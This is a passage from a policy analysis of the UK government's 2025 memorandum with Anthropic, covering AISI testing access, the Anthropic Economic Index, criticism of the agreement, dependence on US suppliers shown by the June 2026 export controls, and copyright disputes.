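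On 3 December, Elmore told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". His answer, published by UK Parliament, fairly describes AISI's usual work and fits what Narayan had announced, but it is incomplete for 2026. Elmore did not name the models AISI had tested or mention that one of the most powerful had reached American users without prior testing by AISI. He may have left this out because the Conservative MP David Reed, whose question he was answering, had asked about the government's talks with Washington rather than AISI's access.

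### What a voluntary arrangement can require

Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September and publish research with it in October without breaching the memorandum. The security clause covers only joint research, so it does not let AISI set a deadline or choose which version of a model it sees. The government can ask for either, and a company that refuses may face bad publicity.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the September reports that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. He is right about the weakness, but compulsory testing might not have helped in this case. Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a British law on models sold in Britain would not have covered it. A binding contract between Anthropic and the British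 government might not have helped much either, because the US government can restrict exports of models, as it did in June.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same reports. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal weakens his argument only slightly, because the White House made the decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about British influence. He pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so leaving it out could mean less thorough testing for everyone.

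Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute for early access. AISI found that recent open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI could therefore study comparable abilities without a company's permission, but not until months after closed models first had them, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing before release.

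### Turning conversations into economic data

Anthropic had launched its Economic Index only days before the memorandum proposed that the government use it. The first edition had no figures for individual countries. Anthropic added those in September 2025, so ministers could not have learned anything specific about Britain from the index in its first seven months.

Anthropic compiles the index from a sample of conversations. For the January 2026 edition, it used about a million conversations held on its Claude.ai service in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026). Claude then answers a set of questions about each anonymised transcript, including whether the user wanted help with work, study or personal life.

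The company also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the American occupations database that GDS used in its careers prototype. One such task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai use in November 2025. Since O*NET lists tasks by occupation, Anthropic can add up the matches to see which kinds of work people use Claude for. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that computer and mathematical tasks came to 34%.

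To compare countries, Anthropic uses a simple ratio:

> Usage index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the world's working-age population

A score of 1 means that people in a country use Claude about as much as expected for its population. Denmark scored 2.1, roughly twice the expected rate.

The UK was among the five countries with the highest total use of Claude.ai in that edition, along with the United States, India, Japan and South Korea. Its share was smaller than that of second-placed India, which had 5.8% of the total. In a separate announcement about its research programme for the UK and Europe, Anthropic wrote that the most common British use was support for academic research, writing and educational content, whereas across Europe it was coding.

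The newest edition, from June 2026, has less about Britain. Its main report (Anthropic, 2026) describes worldwide patterns, such as personal use rising from about 35% of chats on weekdays to almost half at weekends, but gives no separate findings for the UK. When Australia signed its own memorandum with Anthropic in March 2026, the company published *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), which put the country's use at more than four times the level expected for its population. Anthropic does not appear to have published an equivalent study of Britain.

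For a government, the most serious limitation is that the index covers only one company's users. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, and people who use no AI. The June edition added a survey, and Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage records. Anthropic acknowledged that the respondents did not represent the general population. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

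The index also measures tasks rather than jobs. Someone who asks Claude to check a contract may be a lawyer, a tenant or a student, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot conclusively identify users' occupations. A count of conversations also cannot show whether an employer cut staff, hired more people or got the work done sooner. In the survey, 10% of the Claude users who responded thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their jobs within a year, but the survey did not count actual job losses.

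Trends in the data can also be misleading. In August 2025, users delegated tasks outright in more conversations than they worked through them with Claude, which might have led an official to conclude that automation was taking over. By November the order had reversed, with 52% of conversations collaborative and 45% automated. Anthropic suggested that changes to its own products might be part of the reason.

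It is unclear whether DSIT or the government's Future of Work Unit has used the index in its own analysis. Even if either has, this would be weak evidence of the memorandum's influence, because Anthropic publishes the data and any ministry could download it. The memorandum would have made a clearer difference if it had secured British figures that nobody else could get.

### Science, infrastructure and start-ups

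The best-documented project related to the remaining aims is Anthropic's Economic Futures Programme, which offers researchers grants and free use of Claude to study AI's effects on work and productivity. Anthropic launched the programme in the United States and then extended it to the UK and the rest of Europe, starting with a symposium at the London School of Economics for more than a hundred people from government, universities and civil society. The company also promised more detailed data on how Europeans use AI.

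The programme matches the memorandum's aims of supporting universities and improving economic evidence. But Anthropic did not mention the memorandum or name DSIT as a partner when it announced the programme, which also covers EU countries that were not party to the agreement. Anthropic would probably have brought the programme to Britain without the memorandum.

The September dispute bears on the memorandum's science aim as well as on security, because Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for both the life sciences and cyber security. Jones reported that Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the access scheme for life scientists. British laboratories could not use the model at launch.

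The supply-chain clause is the hardest to assess, and Anthropic did not explain it in its 2025 announcement. Narayan addressed a related subject in his October speech, when he set up a task force to protect government systems from attacks by AI. He said two pilots with frontier AI had already found over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Stan, reporting the speech, did not identify the models or connect the pilots with Anthropic.

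The 2025 announcement did not name any start-ups that would benefit. When Anthropic announced the GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers in January 2026, it described the memorandum as a plan to explore how AI could transform public services.

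## Criticism of the agreement and the replies to it

Few critics objected to the Anthropic memorandum itself. In February 2025, most complaints were about the renaming of AISI. That July, campaigners and MPs criticised the government's agreements with AI companies, but mainly the newer and broader ones with OpenAI and Google. Much of the case against the Anthropic memorandum therefore comes from criticism of other agreements, though some of it applies well because the texts are so similar.

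### The renaming and the work on bias

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". AISI's original remit supports both critics, since Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

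The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that using frontier models in defence could itself endanger national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. By contrast, in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, instead of focusing further on a narrow set of risks.

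All four criticised AISI, not Anthropic. Journalists made the connection with industry because the two announcements came together. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the message as saying that safety could not come at the expense of progress. This fairly describes the government's tone, but neither Computing nor Meyer offered evidence that Anthropic had wanted AISI to drop its work on bias.

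Birtwistle had said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take on that work. Kyle (2025) replied in his written statement that DSIT "addresses these issues in other places", meaning the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This was true, but later events have weakened the reply. A later ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the challenge in the past tense and otherwise relies on existing equality and data protection law and on regulators dealing with bias in their own sectors. DSIT closed in July 2026, and the UK government fact sheet on the reorganisation moves work on misinformation to the culture department but doesn't mention bias or AI assurance. Kyle's reply was a weaker guarantee than a standing part of AISI's remit, because it relied on a finite project in a department that no longer exists.

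### Vagueness and accountability

When Chi Onwurah called a government AI agreement "very thin on detail", she was referring to OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum, as Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* shows. She wanted to know what public data OpenAI could use for training, and to be assured that the data would stay in the UK under British law. Martha Dark, who runs the campaign group Foxglove, said public data would be of "enormous commercial value" to the company. DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any purchases would go through the usual processes.

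Computing also pointed out that neither the OpenAI agreement nor Google's included a way to measure success. That criticism applies fully to the Anthropic memorandum, which ends with the same two sentences on legal force as OpenAI's. The worry about data also applies, because the memorandum's science clause refers to British "data assets" without setting terms for their use.

In July 2025 an MP asked what progress DSIT had made with Anthropic since 14 February. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the department that it had "continued to deepen its collaboration" through the Sovereign AI Unit, as part of making Britain "an AI maker, not just a taker". She gave no project, date or result, although GDS engineers had recorded the day before that Claude was writing answers for GOV.UK Chat. Perhaps Clark's officials did not know this, or did not regard Chat as a product of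 the collaboration. The second explanation would fit the other evidence that the memorandum contributed little to Chat.

In March 2026, an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no, but referred the MP to the published texts and gave examples of joint work. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice, and before releasing their models both companies had fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities that AISI helped to find.

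Narayan's reply described activities rather than agreed measures. Narayan gave no target or deadline for the assistant, although Ian Murray had told another MP two days earlier that its pilot would soon finish. The vulnerabilities are the best evidence of practical benefit, but nobody can tell what share the companies fixed without knowing how many AISI found or how serious they were. The answer to the MP's question is probably no, because Narayan had every reason to mention any deliverables the parties had agreed.

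A non-binding agreement can be more specific than the UK's memorandum with Anthropic. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is much more specific. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 is also much more specific in places. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is longer than the UK's memorandum with Anthropic but almost as vague.

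| | UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated |
| **Named tools or sectors** | Anthropic Economic Index | Justice, defence and security, education technology | Four science tools; a version of Gemini for England's curriculum | Economic Index applied to resources, farming, health and finance |
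| **Safety research** | Continue joint research with AISI | May expand work with AISI | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for AISI | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| **Procurement** | No effect on future decisions | Same wording as Anthropic's | No advantage or disadvantage in any competition | No preferential treatment |
| **Personal data** | Privacy is a principle for the government | No terms | No processing between the parties without a data sharing agreement | No terms |

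An outsider could check whether British scientists received priority access to Google DeepMind's tools. In the Australian text, Anthropic agrees to align its local operations with the government's expectations for data centres, while the British memorandum places no similar duty on the company. Neither document has numerical targets, so both would fail the test in the MP's question. But they show that DSIT could have asked for more in February 2025 without making the memorandum binding.

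Kanishka Narayan is almost certainly the minister now responsible for the memorandum. He became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet when DSIT was broken up (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*), and his post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Cabinet Office now oversees AISI and would naturally be responsible for the memorandum too, though the government does not appear to have formally assigned it.

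Responsibility for the related projects is more scattered. GDS is now part of the culture department, while Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that the business department and the Cabinet Office share governance of the Sovereign AI Fund. An MP who repeated the question about deliverables today might need to ask all three departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up DSIT would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

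Onwurah has since raised a different concern, specifically about Anthropic. Matt Clifford, whose Action Plan had recommended partnerships with AI companies, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford's new job is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic when he wrote the plan in 2024. But it makes the lack of published measures more awkward, because without them the government cannot easily show that it judges the partnership on results.

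### Dependence on American suppliers

Kirkwood's article for Tech Policy Press, *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (2025), is mainly about OpenAI, but she counted Anthropic as part of the same pattern. She argued that each partnership builds an American company's technology into public services, which increases the company's market power and makes it harder for regulators to act against a supplier that the state needs. She also objected to informal agreements that avoid competition. A government source had told *The Guardian* that Google's deal did not go out to tender because no money was changing hands.

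Kirkwood overstated one point when she wrote that Anthropic's partnership had "led to" the use of its models in the government's app. GDS could get Claude through Amazon without any partnership.

*From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, names the Anthropic memorandum and raises concerns about very low prices. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the US government for as little as $1, which smaller companies could not match. Once officials have built their work around a product, especially one with proprietary features, switching becomes difficult. Privacy International wants contracts to include strict terms on interoperability and transfer, so that a government can leave. Its pricing evidence is from the US, but DSIT's £0 tender for the jobseekers' assistant was a close British equivalent.

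The usual British precedent is Palantir, an American data company. Narayanan (2025) recalled in *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* that Palantir offered the government data infrastructure for £1 during the Covid pandemic and later won an NHS contract worth about £330 million. This shows why a supplier might consider unpaid work a good investment, although one case cannot establish that the £1 offer secured the later contract.

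The government has answered criticism about lock-in better than criticism about deliverables. It can point to a non-exclusive memorandum, an open tender and Anthropic's undertaking that officials would eventually maintain the jobseekers' assistant themselves. The strongest evidence against lock-in is GDS's switch from OpenAI's models to Claude. The free pilot has also not yet led to any announced paid contract.

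Replacing OpenAI with Anthropic exchanged one American supplier for another. In March 2026 an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK. In a reply published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic, and said that all had headquarters or a significant office in Britain, but he did not say how many were headquartered there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

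### The American restrictions of June 2026

The argument about dependence gained a practical example on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models. These were Mythos 5, which was restricted, and Fable 5, a version of it with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). American officials believed that someone had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

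The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, was not an export. The department now treated access to a model over the internet as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

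Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption for Britain. A source close to Donald Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Narayan said the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", and in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* he gave this as a reason to build up British capability. In doing so, he conceded much of what Kirkwood had argued a year earlier.

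British public services probably lost very little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order did not affect its other models. Trendall had reported the full launch of GOV.UK Chat in May, before Fable 5 came out, so the order could have interrupted Chat only if GDS had moved it to the new model within three days. The Next Web wrote that hospitals and government researchers had found their tools disabled, but named none. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords on 16 June, also mentioned no affected service. Some British organisations may have lost access to Mythos 5 for cyber defence, which would have been more serious than a chatbot outage.

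The debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was mostly about what Britain should do next. Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a "critical vulnerability". Lloyd did not answer directly, but said AISI had tested both models before their release and the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware. She wanted Britain to gain leverage by making technologies other countries could not do without. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, wanted Britain to train its own model and thought it would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. Lloyd promised to take his proposal back to the department.

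The US government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the US government on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option to reimpose the controls. Britain never got its exemption and regained access along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

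Each side of the argument about dependence was partly right. A Gartner analyst quoted in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* advised organisations to design systems that can work with different models, as GDS had done with Chat. This protects a service if one company fails or loses its permission to export, but much less if American restrictions are wider. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the US government's request. A service like Chat could fall back on an older model or an open one that GDS ran itself. Users who need the latest capabilities, such as those defending networks against new attacks, have fewer alternatives.

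The memorandum's aims include securing the supply chain for advanced AI, but it contains no commitment to keep models available.

### Copyright

Publishers objected to the government working with a company that had used pirated books. When DSIT announced the jobseekers' assistant in January 2026, Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay large sums to American authors and publishers over pirated works in its training data. He accepted that the government should use AI tools, but argued that the case for "a firm line on transparency and copyright" grew stronger as public services came closer to AI companies.

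The New Publishing Standard, a trade website hostile to the association's campaign, disputed Conway's argument, saying that a settlement is not an admission of liability and that American cases do not decide British law. Both points are correct, but Conway's argument does not depend on either. A government can ask how a supplier obtained its training data even if no British court has ruled against the company. The website also claimed that government lawyers must have examined the copyright question thoroughly before the partnership went ahead, but gave no evidence.

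In October 2025, a peer asked what assessment ministers had made of Anthropic's use of copyrighted works "before awarding the contract" for GOV.UK Chat. The premise was slightly wrong, because GDS built Chat itself. Baroness Lloyd's answer, published by Parallel Parliament, was that GDS "recognises the importance" of the ethical and legal considerations. She said it chooses models on performance, security, data protection, cost and "alignment with government standards". Copyright is not on the list, unless the last item covers it, and she did not say that anyone had assessed Anthropic's use of copyrighted works.

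The best-known attack from the Lords was on the government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, not on the memorandum. Kidron called the plan "state sanctioned theft", and peers fought it during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Parliament passed the bill in June 2025 after ministers promised a report on AI and copyright. Her complaint was about the law for every AI developer and would stand whether or not the government used Claude.
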